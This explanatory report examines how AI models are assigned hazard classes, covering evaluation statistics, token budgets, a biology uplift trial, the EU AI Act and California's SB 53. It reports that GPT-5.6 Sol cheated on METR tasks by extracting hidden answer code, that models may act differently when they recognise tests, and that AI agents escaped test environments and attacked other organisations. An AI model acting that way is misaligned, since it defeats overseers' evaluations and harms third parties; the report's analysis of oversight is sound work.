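These scores measure companies' written commitments. A company might test more carefully than it promises, or ignore an excellent document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. The standard came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also contributed to the study. Still, the criticism that thresholds are vague doesn't depend on the scoring, since anyone can read the definitions and see how much they let the company decide.

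Two of the three frameworks described here have changed since the study. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a complete rewrite in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Google moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April. Some of the changes address the study's criticisms. For example, Anthropic's trust can now demand outside reviews, and Google has added a short section on governance. But Stelling and colleagues had also criticised companies for not specifying safeguards in advance, and Anthropic has since stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels because it came to consider this too rigid.

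OpenAI has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently from its main framework. The main framework still dates from April 2025. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not published a new version when it announced its doubts about Astra. It was rewriting the framework later that month, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

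## How far can the tests behind a class be trusted?

A hazard class is a claim about what a model can do outside the test, so testers treat the model's score as an estimate of its capability. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators do this without specifying what they mean by capability. If the upper class begins at "10 of these 20 exercises", Model A's score of 14 puts it in that class. But if the class begins at "half of all exercises like these", the 20 exercises are only a sample, and Model A's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent, so it may fall short of the upper class.

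### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model needs 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

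Suppose a rule put a model in the upper class if it could take over this network at least half the time. Ten attempts are too few to confirm that the earlier version belongs below that line and the later one above it, as their results suggest. A model that succeeds exactly half the time would, by chance, succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six.

A 95 percent interval shows how much luck could have affected a test result. Its lower end is the success rate at which a model would do this well or better 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would do this badly or worse 2.5 percent of the time. If the interval includes the threshold, the test hasn't settled the model's class.

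| Result | Success rate | Exact 95% interval | Which side of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | Unclear |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% | Unclear |
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 15% to 49% | Below |
| 66 of 110 | 60% | 50.2% to 69% | Above |

If the success rates stayed the same, about 30 attempts would settle the earlier version's class and about 110 the later one's. The later version needs more because 60 percent is closer to the threshold. Testers who wanted an 80 percent chance of a clear answer would have to plan for roughly 50 and 200 attempts, since the observed rate could drift towards the threshold. They should also fix the number beforehand, because a developer that kept testing until the interval fell on the side it preferred would get the wrong class more often than the 95 percent confidence level implies.

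Money is not the main obstacle. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at narrower hacking tasks, limited to 50 million tokens each, cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. The Last Ones allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. If that doubled the average cost to $20, 200 attempts would cost about $4,000, which is trivial for a company that trains such models.

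Testers often calculate intervals with a shortcut based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this shortcut is unreliable for small tests. The error is worst when a model fails every attempt. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the shortcut gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the testers had proved that the model could never succeed. The exact interval runs from 0 to 31 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, testers would need to see about 60 failures in a row.

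More attempts at the same network would also not show how well a model does on other networks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, runs each model five times on almost all of its 100 tasks, and its headline interval shows how far the score might move with a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. AISI had only two simulated networks, so even 1,000 attempts at each would give very precise success rates for those two without showing how typical the networks were.

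If the upper class instead began when a model could finish the network at all, the same 3 successes would be enough. That may be the better rule for hacking, because an attacker can try again. At a 30 percent success rate, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. On a real network, though, an early failure might alert the defenders and spoil the later attempts.

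### Too small a budget

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and more attempts under the same conditions make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

The token limit for each attempt is one of the easiest test conditions to get wrong. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Testers who set the limit at 10 million could have run Mythos Preview 200 times and seen it fail every time. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts with 2 million tokens but might succeed in 30 percent with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

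The token budget also affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated level of reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the most capable models' estimated horizon at 80 percent reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a class began at 8 hours, the testers' choice of budget would determine whether these models reached it.

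AISI had a good reason for the lower limit, since a fixed limit lets researchers compare models over time. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually gain more from large token budgets, so a fixed limit can increasingly understate their abilities. The study tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, most of them with 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. Scores on medical questions levelled off early, while scores on hacking and difficult mathematics kept rising.

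In some of their tests, the software helped the model by telling it whether each answer was right and letting it try again. A hacker gets similar feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone following bad laboratory advice may not find out for days. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results with large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could do, while results with small budgets show what everyone else could do. A rule should therefore state a budget that fits the attacker it is meant to guard against, which is not always the largest one.

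### Tasks that run out

A test can also be too easy. AISI's narrow hacking tasks include only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54 percent. AISI also can't tell from these tasks how the model would do on week-long ones, because the longest takes 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

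AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. If experts overestimated how long those tasks take, the models' time horizons are also too long.

A failed test can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the equipment, so the test showed little about what it could do to the equipment itself. The later version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who had taken the first result as proof that the model couldn't attack industrial systems would have had to reverse that conclusion after an update that didn't change the model's name.

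### When cheating decides the score

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that gave three very different estimates of the model's time horizon at 50 percent reliability on software tasks. The model often cheated, and METR had to decide how to score the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

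| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what its tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose the upper class began at 50 hours. If METR counted cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's whole interval would fall below that threshold. If METR counted cheating as success, the model would fall far above it. If METR excluded the cheating, its best estimate would be above the threshold, but the interval would extend to both sides because METR would lose all its data on several of the longest tasks. The model's class would therefore depend on the scoring rule, even though its behavior was the same in all three cases.

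How to score an attempt in which the model cheats should depend on the harm being classified. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the research the task was meant to test, so a class for automated research should not count the attempt as a success. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software is a kind of hacking, so a class for hacking should take it into account. Rule-makers need to choose the scoring rule before the test, because a developer that has already seen the result under each rule will prefer the one that suits it.

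METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### A simulated network and a real one

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the model starts with network access and isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. Missing defences make a model look more dangerous than it is. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel out.

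Testing against harder targets can narrow the gap. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A threshold that mentions "well-defended" systems, as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking does, needs evidence from hardened targets, and tests on AISI's two networks could not provide it.

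Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in testing cannot by itself justify a lower class. OpenAI accepts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable.

### From a written test to a laboratory

In biology, the gap between tests and real use is wider because most tests are written exams. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, novices with AI help scored 28 percent, and recent models on their own scored 55 to 61 percent. Developers added safeguards partly because of such scores, but the scores don't show whether a novice with an AI model can keep cells alive.

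*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. They worked for eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

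Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no effect on its main outcome, but the result is also consistent with AI help cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

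Hong and colleagues' trial was too small because the work was harder than they expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI help and 40.4 percent with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The estimate also doesn't determine a model's class, because no developer has said whether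 a 1.4-fold increase counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help.

Even a precise result would have been out of date for a decision made now, because participants began the trial with older models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held people back in the second core task. A newer model might not make these mistakes. People may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

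A null result for one model cannot clear later models. A large positive effect would have stayed useful for longer, because if a 2025 model clearly helped novices, a more capable successor probably would too. The finding could then keep later models in the upper class until someone showed otherwise.

Trials will usually lag behind model releases. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new frontier models appeared while this trial was running, and that companies often plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

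### What to do with an unsettled result

With a **safety margin**, the higher class's duties begin at a score below the true threshold. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers should quantify such a margin before release and allow for gaps in their evaluations and for people getting around safeguards. Under the rule that puts a model in the upper class at a 50 percent success rate, a regulator could set the cutoff for ten attempts at 5 successes or, with a margin, at 3.

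| Upper class begins at | Chance of missing a model that truly succeeds 60% of the time | Chance of catching a model that truly succeeds only 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 17% | 3% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 32% |

The margin nearly eliminates one error but makes the other ten times as common. Nearly a third of the developers with a 20 percent model would pay for controls not intended for models like theirs. More attempts would reduce both errors, so a margin is a poor way to save a few thousand dollars on testing. A margin is more useful against errors that repetition can't fix, such as those caused by too small a token budget. AISI's example of a rise from 5 to 30 percent suggests that such a margin may have to be very wide. A margin also requires a numerical scale, so it can't be applied to a criterion such as "meaningful help".

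Precautionary classification needs no scale, but its drawbacks grow as tests become less able to rule out hazards. Now that models outscore experts on written biology tests, almost every leading model could go into the upper class. That would hinder scientists, because safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions. To move a model out of the upper class, its developer might need a trial like the one in biology, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

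The trial's organiser proposes running such a trial perhaps every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. That would be a reasonable compromise for Model A, whose developer could tighten the safeguards if a trial went badly. It wouldn't work for Model B, and the organiser makes an exception for releases that a company can't reverse.

Outside replication guards against a developer's mistakes and bias. AISI and Irregular each ran their own private hacking tasks, and both found that recent models kept improving with much larger budgets. This is stronger evidence than one laboratory repeating its own test. However, outsiders need access, and the developer usually sets the terms. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that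 relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Replication also repeats any flaw in a shared test. For example, the network in The Last Ones has no defenders, so even ten laboratories running it would not learn how a model performs against a defended network.

Testers can instead combine different kinds of evidence. For hacking, these might include exercises, simulated networks, attacks on hardened targets and reports of what the model has done in real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview in this way, after sceptics objected that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. But two honest people may weigh the same evidence differently. METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical was sensible, but it depended partly on scores that OpenAI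 had supplied, and no outsider could recalculate it.

Testers can limit that freedom by recording in advance what they expect and which results would change the class. Before the results of the biology trial came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both forecasts were far too high, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Without the written forecasts, people could easily have claimed afterwards that the result was no surprise.

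## How does EU law divide the decision?

The EU's AI Act divides the decision between the developer and the European Commission, the EU's executive. A developer must report any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and it can't remove that model from the higher-risk class without the Commission's agreement. Once a model is in that class, its developer largely decides how to grade its hazards.

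### The capability test and the compute shortcut

*Article 51* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model in the class by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act leaves it to the Commission to specify benchmarks for this comparison in later legislation. In the meantime, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Model A's training used 4.5 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

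The developer has to count computing spent on synthetic data and on fine-tuning before release, as well as the main training run. This is in the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* prints beside the article. If Model A's developer used another 2 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning, its total would be 4.7 × 10^25.

A lower threshold helps to identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Model B took 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train, so it counts as an ordinary general-purpose model. Its developer needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but doesn't have to assess systemic risks. A weather model trained with the same amount of computing falls outside the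 rules because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines therefore avoid over-classifying climate models, which Wang and colleagues warned about. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The official text of 27 July 2026 still has the original number. It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. But the class is meant for the most advanced models, and those use ever more computation, which is why Erben and colleagues would raise it to 10^26.

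### Two weeks to notify

*Article 52*, also in the Commission's published text, gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the test or the developer learns that it will. The developer usually learns this before the model meets the test. Model A would pass 10^25 operations about 14 days into its 65-day training run, but its developer would know this before training starts. The guidelines tell developers to estimate the total number of operations before the main run starts. If Model A's developer settles its training plan on 1 March, it should notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training begins in April.

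Early notice is particularly useful for a model that the developer plans to let anyone download. *Recital 112*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the necessary measures may be harder to take after release.

In the notification, Model A's developer has to give its compute estimate to two significant figures, "4.5 × 10^25 FLOP", and describe how it reached that number. It doesn't have to mention that the model completed 14 of 20 hacking exercises, so at this stage the Commission doesn't learn what the model can do.

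A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting operations. If a company plans a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 1.5 × 10^24 for further training, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission.

The guidelines are less clear about a highly capable model that stays below the compute threshold. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, however much computing it took. But under the guidelines, only the compute threshold and a related rule for modified models can trigger this duty until the Commission adopts other benchmarks. If Model B matched the most advanced models, its developer could rely on the guidelines and not notify the Commission, even though the Act would place the model in the upper class.

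### Arguing that Model A doesn't belong

When a developer notifies the Commission that its model exceeds the threshold, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model is not among the most advanced despite the computing used to train it.

The guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer should describe the model's capabilities and include benchmark results, or forecasts if training hasn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises developers to supply any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its design, the number of parameters and training examples, the methods used to select data and train the model, the tools it will use, and how much text it can handle at once.

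Suppose the leading models complete 19 of the 20 hacking exercises and also beat Model A at mathematics, programming and biology. Its developer could submit their scores alongside Model A's and explain why so much training produced a weaker model, perhaps because the model's design was inefficient. The Commission would also consider how far Model A exceeds the threshold. Model A is at four and a half times the threshold, so its developer would probably find it harder to persuade the Commission than one whose model had only just crossed it.

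If the argument succeeded, Model A would leave the class because other models were better, even though it could still find and exploit unknown software flaws. Under the guidelines, "high-impact" doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability, and the level is expected to change over time. This makes sense if the aim is to concentrate supervision on the most advanced models, but as a way of classifying hazard, it has the same fault as a compute threshold tied to the largest known training run.

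The Commission doesn't accept existing or planned precautions as grounds for leaving the class, so it doesn't help Model A's developer that the model completes only 3 exercises when its refusals and filter are working. The developer can, however, use these precautions to meet the duties that come with the class. The EU rule thus keeps hazard and precautions separate, as biologists do.

Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. The developer's duties for the model continue in the meantime, so it gains nothing by dragging out the dispute. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties stop when it informs the developer. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change substantially or if the developer's information was seriously incomplete or misleading. In either case, the developer must notify the Commission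 again.

### When the Commission designates a model

The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that this panel has 60 independent experts. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used in training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission must also consider benchmark results, the model's autonomy, its access to tools, and the number of its users.

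Model B doesn't look dangerous by its size, training compute or number of known users, so the Commission would have to base its case on what the model can do. The Commission would also have to find out about the model, perhaps through its complaint and whistleblower tools or from the panel.

Designation for equivalent capabilities or impact takes effect when the Commission informs the developer. If a developer should have notified the Commission and didn't, the duties apply from the moment the model met the test, and the Commission can fine the developer for the failure to notify.

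A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again. Suppose the Commission designates Model B on 1 February. Its developer can apply from 1 August, and if the Commission refuses on 1 October, it can apply again from 1 April the following year. An unjustified designation could last for more than a year. The procedure covers only models designated under Annex XIII. Model A's developer has no matching procedure under Article 52 and must present its arguments with the notification.

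The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The grades inside the class

The Act has one upper class, so Model A and a far more dangerous model can both be in it. To distinguish between them, developers use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

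Under the Code, developers define their own tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though developers can add other measures, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For hacking, Model A's developer might use these:

| Tier | What the model can do in the developer's tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit published software flaws in at least half the exercises |
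| 2 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in at least half the exercises |
| 3 | Take over a defended network unaided in at least one of ten attempts |

If the 14 successes involved unknown flaws, the developer could put Model A in tier 2. Another company might require success in at least three-quarters of the exercises for tier 2, which would leave Model A in tier 1 with the same score. The requirement for measurable tiers should still help outsiders, because an inspector with the results could check whether Model A met its developer's definition, even if that definition was too lenient.

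A developer that signs the Code describes its tiers in a safety and security framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the framework also covers what triggers an evaluation, how the company forecasts and reduces risks, and who is responsible for them. The developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the individual model, normally before release. The report includes the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and so gives the Commission evidence that the initial notification leaves out.

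Developers also choose which of their staff do this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Dividing the work this way could fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' oversight, provided whoever gives the assurance can contradict the people who want to release the model.

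The Code also asks developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. It makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searches early but can't find a suitable evaluator. The think tank interface had wanted an exception only when a four-week search failed. The first exception is reasonable for a minor update, but the developer makes the initial judgement that the new model is as safe as the old one, and an outsider might usefully check that.

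The AI Office is still working out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's October report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Existing arrangements may not meet that standard. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

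### The first months of enforcement

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

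The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, it will have four to five models per staff member and will have to depend heavily on developers' own reports.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States,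 Europe and Asia received them. Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office must therefore have some idea which companies have models in the class. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public list of systemic-risk models, and no public notification, rebuttal or designation under the AI Act. Developers may well have notified the Commission in private, since the Act doesn't require them to announce it. But without a list, outsiders can't tell whether a model is missing from the class because its developer's rebuttal succeeded, because its developer failed to notify the Commission, or because it never crossed the threshold.

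In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. The decision does not cover the hazard class of the models behind ChatGPT, though news reports can give a different impression. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* explains that the law's upper class covers services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission put ChatGPT in that class because of its reach as a search service.

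Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that on 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many such incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. She added, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that it had learned of some cases from the press. With incomplete information, the Commission can't easily tell when an incident should change its view of a model.

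It is also unclear how far these inquiries can go. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, and noted that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Virkkunen gave a more modest account in November, describing requests for information as the usual first step and saying that the Commission could also open investigations.

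The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that the law does not cover an unreleased model that escapes during a test. Under the guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and its developer must assess systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. If the developer's argument succeeded, the Commission could receive notice of Model A before training but might have little power over what the model did until its release.

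### Assessing a system out of the "high-risk" class

The Act's "high-risk" class covers AI systems rather than models, and system providers have more freedom to classify their own products. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it has a listed sensitive use in a field such as employment, education, credit or policing.

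Even if a system has a listed use, its provider can conclude that it poses no significant risk and isn't high-risk. Article 6 of the Act allows this if, for example, the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person to assess. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. A company whose software converts job applicants' CVs to a standard layout could probably use the exception, but one whose software evaluates and ranks the applicants could not.

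No authority has to approve this decision in advance. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and show it to a national authority on request. The original Act also required the provider to register the system in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in the 2026 amending regulation, but legislators appear to have kept it in a simpler form. Registration is a small burden for the provider, and it tells an authority which systems providers have left out of the class. Without it, the maker of the CV software could avoid scrutiny because no official knew to ask for its reasoning.

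| | Systemic-risk models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a product in the class? | Capabilities, which the law presumes from training compute | Intended purpose, or a role in a regulated product |
| Can the maker take it out? | Only if the Commission accepts its arguments | Yes, for some listed uses, if it records its reasons |
| Do the duties apply during a dispute? | Yes, for a model above the compute threshold | Not until an authority overrules the provider's assessment |
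| When do the main duties begin? | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |

A general-purpose model can end up inside a high-risk system without its developer intending it. If a recruitment company builds a tool on Model A to rank job applicants, the tool is high-risk and the recruitment company is normally its provider. If Model A's developer sells its own chatbot for ranking applicants, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system as well as a systemic-risk model. Under the May 2026 draft guidelines, the developer could also become the provider of a high-risk system if it marketed the chatbot for almost any purpose without excluding such uses.

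The two classes are independent. A small model that couldn't hack anything can be part of a high-risk system if it ranks job applicants, and Model A can be in the systemic-risk class even if nobody uses it for hiring. The AI Office supervises Model A and, according to Mondaq, systems that Model A's developer builds on it, but a national authority would usually supervise the recruitment company's tool. That authority might therefore have to judge a system whose underlying model it had never examined.

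## How do the United States and other countries divide the decision?

No US federal law sorts AI models into hazard classes. California lets the largest developers write their own capability thresholds and can fine them for breaking their own rules. The federal government uses a classified test to decide which models should have a security review, and developers can choose whether to take part.

### California enforces the developer's own rules

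California's legislature decided which models and companies to cover in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies with frontier models have lighter duties.

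Model A took 4.5 × 10^25 operations to train, so it is in the EU's upper class but outside California's law. If its developer used another 6 × 10^25 operations for further training, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the law would apply. Model B would stay far below California's threshold.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. But the company decides how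 capable a model has to be before these risks call for precautions.

Suppose Model A's developer has done the extra training and earns enough to be covered. The retrained model still completes 14 of the 20 hacking exercises.

| What the developer does | Could the state penalise it? |
|---|---|
| Starts its upper class at 10 exercises, then skips the precautions for that class | Yes, for breaking its own framework |
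| Starts its upper class at 15 exercises, so the model stays below it | Not for choosing a lenient threshold |
| Moves the threshold from 10 to 15 and publishes the change with a justification within 30 days | Probably not, since no official has to accept the justification |
| Announces that the model completed only 8 exercises | Yes, if the false figure is material, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable |

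The last case gives the state an indirect way to dispute a class. If a company called a model harmless when its own tests showed otherwise, the Attorney General could challenge that statement without having to propose a better threshold.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent of turnover. A California Assembly analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch".

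The state also gets limited information. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models its own staff use, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public records requests.

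*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The European Commission can test a model itself, but SB 53 gives officials no right to do so. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

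Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. The state separately reviews who is covered. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to make any change.

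### What the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex tested

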